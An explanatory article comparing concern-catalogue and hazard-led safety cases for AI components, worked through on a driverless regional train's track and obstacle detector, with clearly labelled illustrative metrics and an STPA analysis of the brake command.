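# Arguing that an AI system is safe: showing that known concerns are absent, compared with showing that hazards are controlled

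## What a safety case must show, and two ways to show it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers of trains, cars and industrial control equipment write safety cases so that auditors and other outsiders can check the reasoning. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 calls this an "assurance case". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's description of it as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" made up of a top-level claim, the argument for that claim, the supporting evidence and explicit assumptions.

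Machine learning has made safety cases harder to write, and engineers have responded in two ways. One is to take a catalogue of known AI weaknesses and show that each is absent from the system or has been dealt with. The other is to identify the ways the whole system could hurt people and show that each is under control. Both approaches are meant to support the same top-level claim, but they need different evidence.

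### Basic terms

Harm here means injury or death. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a train not braking for a person on the track. The person may still step aside in time, so a hazard can occur without causing harm.

Risk takes in both how often something dangerous happens and how bad the result is. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the usual formula:

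risk = exposure × severity

On this measure, an event that happens once in a thousand journeys and kills ten people carries the same risk as one that happens once in a hundred journeys and kills one person. A mitigation is anything that lowers the risk, such as a second type of sensor. The risk that remains after all mitigations is the residual risk. It is never zero, and a safety case only has to show that it is not unreasonable.

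"Safe enough" also depends on where and when the system runs. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as places, weather, traffic, speeds and times of day. A safety case for a car designed for motorways does not cover driving on mountain roads. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* quotes a railway version of the definition from the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which also covers every entity relevant to the AI system. For a train, the domain includes other traffic and fixed objects along the line as well as the weather.

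### A regional train without a driver

Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but only in closed and controlled surroundings. Regional trains run through open country, where the driver currently watches for people, fallen trees and landslides on the line. The research project safe.trAIn, which ran in Germany from January 2022 to March 2025, studied how to argue that an AI system does this part of the driver's job safely. Siemens led the 17 partners, including research institutes, standards bodies and inspection companies, on a budget of about €23 million.

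Railway engineers grade automation from 0, where a driver does everything by sight, to 4, where no operating staff are on board and a control centre can step in. The project covered grades 3 and 4. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), Siemens Mobility's final report on its share of the work, states that no product existed for fully automatic running in open surroundings. Methods from self-driving cars were a starting point, but they do not carry over directly. Fraunhofer's final report, *safe.trAIn* (Weiß, Drabek and colleagues), attributes this to the stricter approval rules on railways, the longer range that the sensors need and the difficulty of explaining what a neural network does.

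The perception system must detect people on the track, who might be workers, trespassers or children at play. It must also detect obstacles heavy enough to injure the passengers in a collision, such as rocks, cars or other trains.

The track detector is a neural network that labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. Software combines this result with the camera's calibration and a three-dimensional map to predict the train's path. The system defines three zones around that path. It only observes objects in the outermost zone, prepares to react to objects in the warning zone, and triggers an immediate safety reaction to objects in the danger zone. Other detectors, some learned and at least one without AI, find the objects using cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A fusion stage merges their detections, and monitors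 check the components while the train is running.

With this layout, the system must both detect a person and place them correctly in relation to the track. If the track detector puts the rails two metres too far to the left, and neither the map nor a monitor corrects the error, the system may treat someone standing on the track as a bystander.

The project took a human driver as its yardstick: the system should be, overall, as good as a driver. Because a regional train rarely meets an obstacle, the engineers set the target per encounter. They used the probability of failure on demand, the share of occasions needing a safety function on which the function fails, and set it at 1%. A risk analysis with event trees led them to this figure. It also matches an estimate from 1993 of how often human drivers make errors. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a conference talk on the project, treats the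 figure as equivalent to one minus recall, where recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds:

recall = objects found ÷ (objects found + objects missed)

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall

A system that finds 990 of 1,000 people on the track therefore just meets the target in the scenarios the engineers chose for the test.

Meller and her co-authors say the project aimed to show the procedure for a safety proof, not to produce a complete one for a train ready to enter service. Most of the testing was in simulation because test runs on a working railway are difficult and costly.

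### Why testing against a specification falls short

Conventional software has a specification, and testers check the program against it. For a train's door controls, for example, an engineer specifies that the doors must stay locked while the train is moving, a programmer writes code to meet that requirement, and a tester tests it. If the test fails, someone can find the faulty line, and if it passes, the tester can read the code to see which other situations it covers.

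In a neural network, a training procedure rather than a programmer produces the corresponding part, by adjusting a very large number of parameters until the outputs fit the training data. Those parameters determine how the network behaves, but no engineer can point to the ones that make the track detector recognise wet rails. Schnitzer and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the resulting difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified.

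A train's surroundings make it harder to specify what a machine must do in place of a driver. Deutsche Bahn requires drivers to watch the line, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead wire, and to look out for irregularities that could endanger the train. Drivers recognize an irregularity when they see one, but Meller and colleagues point out that engineers have to put the rule into numbers for a machine. They must specify the distance at which the system has to detect an object, given the object's size, how reflective its surface is, and the light.

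Such a list, however long, cannot cover everything in a camera image. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road junction. An abstract description of it covers lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, but a component that works on colour images also depends on illumination, weather, colours and textures. At the level of individual pixels, the combinations are practically infinite. An operational design domain can therefore describe the relevant part of the world only coarsely. Engineers can use it to decide what data to collect, but they then have to record in many real situations and hope to capture the details that nobody thought to specify.

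Engineers test on a sample, which may leave out rare events. A rare event with severe consequences can matter as much to safety as a common one with slight consequences. The world also changes after the data are collected. For example, electric scooters appeared on roads after many datasets were made, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that testing against requirements becomes impossible for such systems, since a cautious statistical estimate would need an impractically large number of test images. That is too strong if it means that tests are useless, since safe.trAIn tested both single components and the whole perception system. But passing a test reveals less about untested cases for the track detector than for the door control. A tester can read the door control's code to reason from tested cases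 to untested ones, while the track detector has no such code and needs some other argument to support that inference.

### From a weakness in the network to a hazard

Both arguments rely on how a weakness inside an AI component leads to danger outside it. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, models this process. It deals with "the safety of the intended functionality", which covers dangers that arise when every part works as built but the car still does the wrong thing. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, extend the model by adding safety concerns at the start. In their example of a car that has to obey stop signs, the chain runs as follows.

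1. Safety concern: the training data for the car's network contained nothing similar to a certain kind of stop sign.
2. Functional insufficiency: as a result, the network does not generalise to signs of that kind. This is a standing shortcoming, and it may go unnoticed for years.
3. Triggering condition: one day the car comes to a junction that has such a sign.
4. Output insufficiency: the network does not recognise the sign correctly.
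5. Hazardous behaviour: the car does not stop.

A safety concern makes wrong outputs more likely, and wrong outputs make hazardous behaviour more likely, but neither step is certain. A network sometimes identifies an unfamiliar sign correctly. It may also mistake the sign for a different one that requires stopping too, in which case the car still stops and there is no hazard.

The same wrong output can also have different causes. In a second example from the same paper, the network misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead it. The network may have seen thousands of stop signs of that kind in training. The concern here is brittleness, meaning that a small, deliberate change to the scene can make the network's answer wrong. More pictures of unusual signs would help in the first case but do little in the second, where remedies include training on adversarial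 examples and cross-checking the camera against another sensor.

The same chain applies to the train. Suppose the track detector's training images include hardly any snow. The detector is then poor at tracing rails under snow, but this has no effect until the first heavy snowfall. Then it marks the track in the wrong place, the danger zone shifts with it, and the train does not brake for a person on the line. If the lidar and the map correct the error, the chain ends before the last step.

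Abrecht and colleagues define a "safety concern" as the source of a functional insufficiency in a neural network. Schnitzer and colleagues define the term more widely, as "AI-specific, underlying issues that may negatively impact the safety of a system", and it has this wider meaning from here on. It includes poor choices by the developers as well as flaws in the data or the network. Some earlier work calls the same things "AI hazards". That name is confusing because a wrong label in a dataset, for example, is not a hazard in the ordinary sense. It can hurt someone only through what the whole train does.

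### The two arguments

A concern-led argument enters the chain at step 1. It goes through the possible sources of trouble in the AI components and shows that each is absent or sufficiently mitigated. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Established methods have shown that the system is safe enough, apart from any risk that its AI components add.
2. AI components add risk only through safety concerns.
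3. The catalogue contains every safety concern that matters for this system in its operational design domain. (Completeness premise)
4. For each concern in the catalogue, evidence shows that it is absent or sufficiently mitigated.
5. Therefore the system is safe enough for its stated use.

The second premise reflects the central idea of Schnitzer and colleagues, who treat safety concerns as the gaps that AI opens up in the usual methods, so that dealing with all the concerns closes the gaps. The fourth premise takes the most work to establish, and they do it by breaking each concern down into requirements that evidence can show to be met or not met. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) apply this approach to the train in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. They write that demonstrating the safety of the obstacle detection requires showing that all the concerns are sufficiently mitigated. The first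 premise is needed because nobody in this group offers the catalogue as a whole safety case. Schnitzer and colleagues state that it gives no estimate of the probability that the system will cause harm, and that other safety measures are needed alongside it.

A hazard-led argument enters at step 5, with what the vehicle does:

1. The system can harm people only by way of a hazard.
2. The hazard analysis has found every hazard that matters for this system in its operational design domain. (Completeness premise)
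3. For each hazard found, evidence shows that the design removes it or controls it.
4. The residual risk from all the hazards together is acceptable for the stated use.
5. Therefore the system is safe enough for its stated use.

For the train, the analysis would begin with the failures to brake for a person and for a heavy obstacle. Meller and colleagues report that the project derived its hazards and risks by comparison with a human driver, rather than through the explicit risk analysis it had first planned. The third premise must show that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1%. A miss counts toward that limit whether bad labels, snow or dust on the lens caused it.

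One completeness premise is about a list of weaknesses in the AI components and how people built them, and the other is about a list of things the whole train might do. For the first list, Zeller and Schnitzer note that published catalogues of concerns "do not claim to be complete", and they recommend adding any new concern that a particular use reveals. ISO 21448 allows for gaps in what engineers know about the situations a vehicle will meet. It requires them to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field for previously unidentified risks.

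## The case for working through a catalogue of known concerns

Engineers at Bosch and Siemens developed the concern-led argument while working on neural networks for cars and trains. Both industries already have accepted methods for showing that conventional hardware and software are safe, but those methods offer little guidance on machine learning. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50126, which covers railway applications, do not yet address developing or assuring machine learning models. EN 50716, a 2023 standard for railway software, describes the difficulties of AI only in general terms, in an annex.

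The concern-led argument keeps the established methods and adds a list of the weaknesses that AI introduces. Researchers have studied these weaknesses for years. Zeller describes the aim as closing the gap between assuring AI-based systems and assuring conventional software.

### Why a list could close the gap

Safety engineers distinguish random faults from systematic ones. A relay wearing out is a random fault, and engineers can estimate how often it happens. A design error is systematic, because it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Software engineers have long controlled the causes of systematic faults during development, through coding rules, reviews and prescribed tests. IEC 61508 contains tables that recommend measures for particular problems.

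According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the new problems that AI brings are also mainly systematic. A training set with no examples of snow is a development mistake, much like a missing case in a program. A catalogue of AI concerns therefore extends an existing practice to a new kind of component. Their method borrows the tabular format of IEC 61508, so auditors already know how to check such a table.

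A catalogue also helps where the usual search for causes gets stuck. Engineers often draw a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches down into everything that could have caused it. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, explain that this works badly for neural networks, since people can hardly ever trace a wrong output to a cause inside the network. On the train, the tree would end at a box labelled "the detector misses the person". The catalogue supplies possible causes to put under that box, such as wrong labels or training images that included nobody lying down.

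The same weaknesses recur across projects. Wrong labels harm a network trained on labelled examples, whether it detects rails or tumours. General guidance on machine learning safety tends to leave each team to discover such weaknesses for itself. Schnitzer and colleagues make this point about AMLAS, a published process for building safety arguments along the development stages of a machine learning component. AMLAS does not presume any specific shortcomings of AI. Zeller and Schnitzer add that when another group applied it to a pedestrian detector, the argument became huge even for a very restricted operational design domain, and it was still unclear whether the argument was complete. A catalogue gives a reviewer a definite list to check the argument against, though it does not remove the doubt about completeness.

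### How the catalogues grew

Willers and colleagues, who work at Bosch, listed nine concerns about deep neural networks that perceive the road:

- The data used in development are a poor approximation of the real world.
- The world changes after training.
- People cannot follow how the network arrives at its outputs.
- Nobody knows how the network behaves in rare critical situations.
- The network's confidence values are unreliable, and often too high.
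- Small changes in the input can change the output (brittleness).
- The test data are too similar to the training data.
- The network and its test results depend on the quality of the labels.
- The usual performance measures take too little account of safety.

Some of these concerns cause wrong outputs directly. Others, such as the difficulty of following the network's reasoning, make its safety hard to assess. The last concern is that common measures don't reflect how much an error matters. If a car is driving at 30 km/h, missing a pedestrian 500 metres away will hardly ever matter, but these measures count it the same as missing a pedestrian right in front of the car.

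Willers and colleagues paired the nine concerns with ten ways of mitigating them. They listed five for brittleness, including targeted tests and training on adversarial examples, but only one for overlap between test and training data, which is a set of rules for dividing up the data. They also wrote that it "remains an open question when a specific safety concern is sufficiently mitigated", because engineers often cannot derive the necessary threshold by analysis. The later work at Siemens is largely an attempt to answer that question systematically.

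Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, revised the list after feedback from safety experts and engineers. Six of the nine concerns stayed the same. They split the broad one about unrepresentative data into four, extended two others, and added two new ones, which makes fourteen. They grouped these by where the trouble comes from:

- *Open world:* the operational design domain is impossible to specify in full detail, the data do not cover it sufficiently, and it changes over time.
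- *Data:* information leaks between training and test sets, labels are poor, the data are biased, or they come from a different source than the data in operation (another camera, for example).
- *Network:* design choices have side effects, uncertainty is hard to measure, and the network is brittle and incomprehensible.
- *Analysis and evaluation:* what developers intend, specify and obtain may differ, performance measures ignore safety, and predictions for rare cases are unknown.

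Only the data and network groups are specific to deep learning. The other two apply to any component of a self-driving car, so the list already includes some concerns that AI does not introduce. Some entries also overlap. Abrecht and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because one mitigation can then address several concerns, and they would rather list a concern twice than lose a distinction. For instance, a change in the outside world and a change of camera both shift the network's inputs, but the developers control only the camera.

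*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues at Siemens, 2023) lists 24 "AI hazards" for AI systems in general. It takes the idea of a list from the European machinery directive, which has an annex of typical machine hazards. The entries come from literature on driving, healthcare, ethics, security and other fields. Most of the hazards are safety concerns, but some, such as harm to users' privacy, go beyond safety.

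Each entry in the catalogue has a life-cycle stage, a mode and a level. The stage shows when to act: during scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The mode shows how to act. A technical concern, such as overfitting (when a network fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data), can be measured. A procedural concern, such as a poor choice of model, needs a documented justification that a second person checks. A socio-technical concern, such as discriminatory data, needs both numbers and a judgement about social values. The level shows who should act. Developers can deal with a problem in the AI software, but a problem in the whole application, including its hardware and surroundings, also needs people who know the field. For example, incorrect data labels are a technical concern in the AI software that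 arises during data collection and preparation.

The safe.trAIn project adapted this list for the driverless train. It dropped the entries on the degree of automation, data privacy and data poisoning (an attacker planting harmful examples in the training set) and added one on integrating the AI component with the rest of the system. That left 22 concerns. The table groups them by the kind of evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer describe.

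| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Reviews and documentation | Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; untrustworthy data source; missing understanding of the data; poor model design choices |
| Documentation over the whole life cycle and a user manual | Inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders |
| A defined process for describing the domain | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain |
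| Checks on the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting into training and test sets |
| Measurements on the trained network | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Established practice for safety-critical software | Integration issues |
| Tests on the target hardware | AI-related hardware issues |
| Trials on test tracks, or in normal service without control of the vehicle | Operational data issues |
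| An argument that the concern is irrelevant | Concept drift |
| Not demonstrated within the project | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift |

Fewer than half of the concerns require measurements on data or a network. For many of the others, the evidence is a document, a review or a defined way of working, as it often is for conventional safety-critical software.

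### The European check lists

Schnitzer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their use of a list was in line with European work on "Check Lists for AI Risk Management" (CLAIRM). JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for this work and writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The original proposal appears in *AI Risk Management*, a notice from BSI, the British national standards body. The check lists would form part of a European standard on risk management, as a non-exhaustive, informational catalogue of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures.

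The check lists have since been separated from the standard. The committee finished a draft of the standard in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The version for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), came out in May. Its table of contents shows no check lists, only a short annex with examples of hazards and the harm they can lead to. In July 2026, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still showed the check lists as under development, now as a separate technical report that did not yet have a number.

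As of July 2026 the committee had not published the check lists. A technical report of this kind gives information but sets no requirements, so a company could follow the standard without consulting them. Under the draft standard, a provider starts with the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, estimates each risk, and then chooses controls, which is closer to the hazard-led argument. Europe's standards writers are therefore giving the catalogue a smaller role than the 2024 paper suggested.

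### From a concern to a requirement

A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test. The *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns*, the method Schnitzer and colleagues built for the train, makes such concerns testable in four steps.

1. *Select.* A team of AI specialists, safety engineers and people who know the field starts from a published list and picks the concerns that matter for the system. "Problems with synthetic data" matters only if the developers use synthetic data.
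2. *Decompose.* The team breaks each concern down into goals for the particular use. Fog and heavy rain matter for a train on an open line but generally not for a vehicle inside a factory. The team continues until the goals are specific enough for a measurement to mean something.
3. *Set verifiable requirements.* For each goal, the team writes one or more requirements with a yes-or-no answer. Many of them compare a measurement with a threshold. Others depend on judgement. For poor design choices, for example, the requirement could be that a certain number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for the design, with more experts for a more critical system.
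4. *Measure and mitigate.* Engineers take the measurements at the appropriate stages of the life cycle. If a requirement fails, they apply a mitigation and measure again, until the system meets all the requirements.

In the resulting argument, a system that meets all the requirements under a goal achieves that goal, and if it achieves all the goals under a concern, the concern is absent. These inferences are valid only if the requirements cover everything the goal means and the goals cover everything the concern means. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a team can lose information when it breaks a concern down, and add that every top-down safety argument has this difficulty.

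The thresholds also need care, because a score for one component does not directly show how safe the train is, and fixed limits can create what they call "a false sense of confidence". They ask the mixed team to discuss whether the evidence is adequate and to record the discussion in the safety case.

### The method applied to the track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns for the track detector, the network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They give the formulas but do not set the thresholds. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

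The requirements need a measure of how well the detector does. Schnitzer and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), which compares the detector's mask with the correct one:

IoU = pixels marked in both masks ÷ pixels marked in at least one mask

Suppose the track covers 9,000 pixels and the detector marks 9,200, of which 8,600 are correct. The two masks together cover 9,000 + 9,200 − 8,600 = 9,600 pixels, so the IoU is 8,600 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.90. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The score falls both when the detector misses part of the track and when it marks ground beside it. The mean IoU over a set of images is the performance indicator (PI).

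The detector learns from images in which someone has marked the track, and these labels can be inaccurate. Networks tolerate random labelling errors fairly well, but systematic errors are more dangerous because the network can learn them as if they were correct. For example, one annotator may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure.

The team therefore requires annotators to follow quality guidelines when they label the images, and to pass a test on those guidelines. A human inspector must also review more than a set percentage of the labels.

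Another requirement concerns the effect of errors that remain. Engineers train one copy of the detector on accurate labels and another on labels that they have deliberately made worse, for instance by shifting some of the masks a few pixels sideways. Everything else about the training stays the same. They then test both copies on separate images with accurate labels, D_test:

|PI_acc(D_test) − PI_inacc(D_test)| ≤ ε

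Here ε is the largest difference the team allows, and the team must fix it in advance. If the copies score 0.900 and 0.885 and ε is 0.02, the difference is 0.015 and the detector meets the requirement. The result covers only the type of error that the engineers introduced. It would not show what happens if annotators had left out the same kind of railway switch in every image, so the guidelines and reviews have to deal with such omissions.

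Finally, software searches for suspicious labels. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest confident learning, which estimates how a dataset's labels relate to the true ones and gives each image a score. If an image scores below a threshold, the team must correct its label or remove the image.

**Synthetic data.** There are few real recordings of people or obstacles in front of trains, so developers generate images by simulation, by altering real pictures or with generative models. The danger is that the detector does well on artificial images and worse on real ones. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. The requirement is:

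|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε

Suppose the detector scores 0.91 on synthetic images and 0.88 on real ones, and the allowed gap is 0.02. The actual gap is 0.03, so the detector fails the requirement. The team isn't allowed to raise the limit to 0.03, because it had to set the limit beforehand. It has to change something else, for example by making the simulated rails and lighting more realistic, and then train and measure again. If the scores are now 0.90 and 0.89, the gap is 0.01 and the detector meets the requirement.

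This comparison is fair only if the two sets of images are alike in other ways. If most of the synthetic scenes are sunny and most of the real ones rainy, the gap partly reflects the weather. Both sets must also be large enough for the difference to be statistically meaningful. The formula only compares the two scores, so a detector that scores 0.60 on both sets passes. The team needs a separate requirement to ensure the detector performs well.

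Schnitzer and colleagues consider equal scores insufficient in any case, because the result depends heavily on which images the team has chosen. They add a check on what happens inside the network. Engineers record how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to real and to synthetic images, and then compare the two distributions of responses:

Δ(P_real, P_synth) ≤ ε

Δ measures the distance between the distributions, and this requirement has its own threshold. If the distance is 0.14 and the threshold is 0.10, the detector is processing the two kinds of image differently even though its scores on them are close, so the concern is unresolved.

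**Lack of robustness.** The international vocabulary standard for AI defines robustness as maintaining the intended performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so the team must specify which ones it means. Schnitzer and colleagues first set aside adversarial attacks, because a risk analysis had found it extremely unlikely that anyone would craft images to mislead the train. They also doubt that testing for such attacks has a technical benefit. The requirement here is a written argument approved by a team with the right expertise.

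Willers and colleagues had taken the threat more seriously for cars. An attacker can put a misleading pattern in a vehicle's surroundings without hacking the vehicle, so the method works on many vehicles at once. The exclusion for the train depends on a judgement about what attackers are likely to try. Engineers would have to revisit it if someone produced a printed pattern that could hide the track from the detector.

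For natural disturbances, the description of the operational design domain yields six conditions. Real images of all of them are scarce, so engineers alter ordinary images, for example by changing the brightness, and have to show that the altered images are realistic enough. The detector must reach a minimum score v for every condition i:

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i for all i

The minimum can differ between conditions, depending on how likely and how severe each one is. With invented scores, the result could look like this:

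| Condition | Score | Minimum | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.87 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Poor lighting | 0.86 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Dust, droplets or lens defects | 0.84 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Bad weather | 0.78 | 0.82 | No |
| Track partly hidden | 0.81 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Geometrical changes to the image | 0.88 | 0.85 | Yes |

The detector's average score of 0.84 exceeds the average minimum of about 0.83, but it fails because the formula requires a sufficient score in each condition. The team might retrain it with more images of fog and rain, but Schnitzer and colleagues warned in 2023 that gains in robustness can reduce a network's overall performance. If the weather score rises to 0.83 but the lighting score drops to 0.84, the detector fails on lighting instead.

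The list of six conditions may be incomplete, so the method also requires engineers to search for unknown conditions that make the detector perform badly. They might find, for example, that a fence's shadow can look like a rail. They collect such cases in another test set, and the detector must reach a minimum score on that set too.

Schnitzer and colleagues offer these measurements to illustrate how to derive evidence. They do not claim that the measurements are enough to show that the three concerns are absent.

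### What "absent" can mean

The wording has changed. In the 2023 framework, engineers reduce the effect of each concern to a tolerable level. The 2024 paper on the *Landscape* mostly refers to demonstrating the "absence" of concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer, describing the finished train project in 2025, still use that word in places but mostly write that concerns are "sufficiently mitigated". The change matters because engineers can close a concern in four ways, and "absent" accurately describes only some of them.

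A concern may not apply to the system. The 2023 framework includes a trial on a network that detects faults in power grids, based on about four hours of interviews with the lead data scientist and an expert in the field. They ruled out discriminative data bias because the network uses only voltage and current measurements. The train project dismissed concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the correct output, arguing that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That argument is convincing for people, but other obstacles may change more, since new kinds of vehicle do appear at level crossings. However, an unfamiliar vehicle could also count as data drift, which the project kept on its list. Such decisions rest on arguments about how the system is used, so they hold only as long as that use stays the same.

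A concern can apply to a system and still turn out to be absent. For example, any developer who divides data into training and test sets could let images from one recording end up in both. Engineers can compare the two sets and find that no recording appears in both. They can show absence in this everyday sense mostly for concerns about things that people can inspect directly, such as files and records.

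More often, the weakness is still present but within a set limit. After the second round of training in the example, the detector still did slightly worse on real images than on synthetic ones. This difference, the reality gap, had shrunk to 0.01, and the team had decided beforehand to accept up to 0.02. Whether that is safe depends on why the team chose 0.02, so an auditor would need to see their reasons as well as the measurement.

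Finally, a weakness can remain unchanged while something else limits its effect. The power-grid network was still a black box after the trial. The developers planned a dashboard that would show a human operator the data behind each alarm and let the operator decide whether to act. On the train, lidar could make up for a camera that works poorly in fog. The evidence then has to cover the dashboard or the lidar, because tests of the network alone cannot show whether the protection works.

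The concern-led argument can accept all four, since its fourth premise requires only that each concern be absent or sufficiently mitigated. But if a safety case records every concern as "absent", readers can't tell which kind of evidence supports each entry or which later change would reopen the question. For example, a new use of the system could introduce a concern that did not apply before, and a failed sensor could remove the protection against one that was always there.

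### Practical gains

Even engineers who doubt that a catalogue is enough for a whole safety case may find it useful, because much of the work can be reused from one project to the next. Abrecht and colleagues kept their list of problems separate from the solutions for this reason. A concern such as poor labelling is the same for every network that perceives the road, while a mitigation usually needs adapting to a particular system and task.

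A catalogue also makes it easier to divide the work. Safety engineers, data engineers, machine learning engineers and testers often work in different teams, and a weakness can go unaddressed because no team takes responsibility for it. If the catalogue sorts concerns by source or by stage, each team can see which ones it has to handle and where it depends on others. Teams can also act early. Correcting the labelling guidelines before annotators start takes less work than retraining and retesting a finished detector.

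The *Landscape* method uses a table with columns for the concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, measure and component. A concern that affects several stages or components gets several rows. An auditor can filter the table to see all the evidence about the track detector, or everything the team had to do while preparing the data. The auditor can also see which concerns have no measure. The 2023 framework also requires the team to document a reason for each concern it leaves out, so a reviewer can challenge the omission.

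In the train project, software produced part of this evidence automatically. Each time developers trained a new version of a network, the same pipeline could run many of the tests and file the results for the safety case. Without this automation, the table would be hard to keep up to date, because each mitigation can change results the team has already recorded. Some of the work stayed manual, such as checking data quality with a tool that produces three-dimensional histograms, which an expert has to inspect to decide whether the data are good enough.

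## The case for starting from the hazards of the whole system

A track detector only marks pixels, so it cannot injure anyone by itself. Its errors become dangerous only when a heavy train runs at speed along a line that people can walk onto. The same detector would do much less harm in a train that moves slowly through a fenced depot. Supporters of the hazard-led argument conclude that nobody can tell from the detector alone how good it has to be. Engineers have to work out how the train could hurt people and what it must do to prevent that before they can decide what each component must contribute. What the train must do is the same whether a neural network, a conventional program or a human driver monitors the line.

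*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can harm such a patient, so the researchers counted how often the model recommended one. It did so in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians in the same cases. The researchers then penalised large changes during training and gave the model the relative change in dose as an extra input. The share fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' figure. The researchers counted dose changes because they knew how patients come to harm, and a general list of AI weaknesses would probably not have led them to do so.

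### Two older methods

Engineers have several established ways to search for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system, how each part can fail, and the consequences of each failure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team goes through a design and applies guide words such as "none", "more" or "late" to each flow or signal.

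In *D8.3*, a safety analysis for an EU railway research programme, Foreste and Viacava (2026) apply elements of both methods to driverless main-line trains. They analyse three on-board modules, which drive the train, react to incidents and exchange data with the trackside. For every output of every function in these modules, they consider five failures: the output comes when it should not, does not come, comes early, comes late, or is incorrect. They then trace the effect from the function to the module and from the module to the whole train. One entry covers a request for too much traction.

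Under the specification, the driving module needed only "basic integrity", the lowest and cheapest safety level, but Foreste and Viacava could not confirm in their analysis that this was enough. The designers therefore have to change the specification, for instance by adding an independent safeguard. Concerns about the same module had come up in an earlier project, but the safety experts and designers on that project had hardly any contact, and some of the gaps remained.

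Foreste and Viacava acknowledge that examining functions one at a time cannot reveal a hazard that arises from how people operate the train rather than from the failure of a listed function. To find such hazards, they recommend a second analysis that starts from the operation of the whole system.

### STPA and the brake command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the whole system. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer and critic of safety cases, developed it and published the standard handbook with John Thomas in 2018. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts together fail to keep the system within safe limits. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes the method in four steps. A simplified analysis of the train's brake command can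 illustrate them.

**Losses and hazards.** Engineers begin with the losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the train, these include the death or injury of a person on the track and the death or injury of a passenger. The engineers then identify the hazards that can lead to these losses. The handbook's definition, which Mylius (2025) quotes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, assumes the worst case in the surroundings. Here the worst case is a person who does not step aside. Three hazards matter for the brakes:

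- H1: The train approaches a person or a heavy obstacle in the danger zone and does not stop in time.
- H2: The train brakes or stops in a way that endangers its passengers.
- H3: The train moves while passengers are getting on or off.

Engineers rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. H1 becomes "the train must stop before it reaches a person or a heavy obstacle in the danger zone". This is already a safety requirement, and it contains nothing about AI.

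**Control structure.** Next, the engineers draw a diagram showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In a simple version for the train, control-centre staff can order it to stop or continue, and an on-board controller sends commands to the brakes. The perception system reports objects on the line, and other sensors report the train's speed and brake pressure. Controllers can be people, programs or organisations, and each acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. The neural networks in this diagram supply information to the on-board controller, so engineers have to consider what the controller will do when that information is false, late or missing.

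**Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the engineers consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The following table lists them for the brake command.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake although a person is standing on the track. | H1 |
| Given needlessly | The controller brakes hard for a plastic bag, and standing passengers fall. | H2 |
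| Given too late | The controller brakes after the last point from which the train could stop. | H1 |
| Released too soon | The controller releases the brakes while the person is still on the track, or while the train is standing at a sloping platform. | H1, H3 |

Each entry names a situation as well as a command, because the same command can be right in one place and dangerous in another. In a similar case from Foreste and Viacava, a train at a station without its holding brake applied can roll and injure passengers, but only if the track slopes.

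A target for missed objects does not cover the needless command. A detector that reported an obstacle in every image would never miss a person, but it would also keep the train from moving. The engineers need a separate limit on false alarms.

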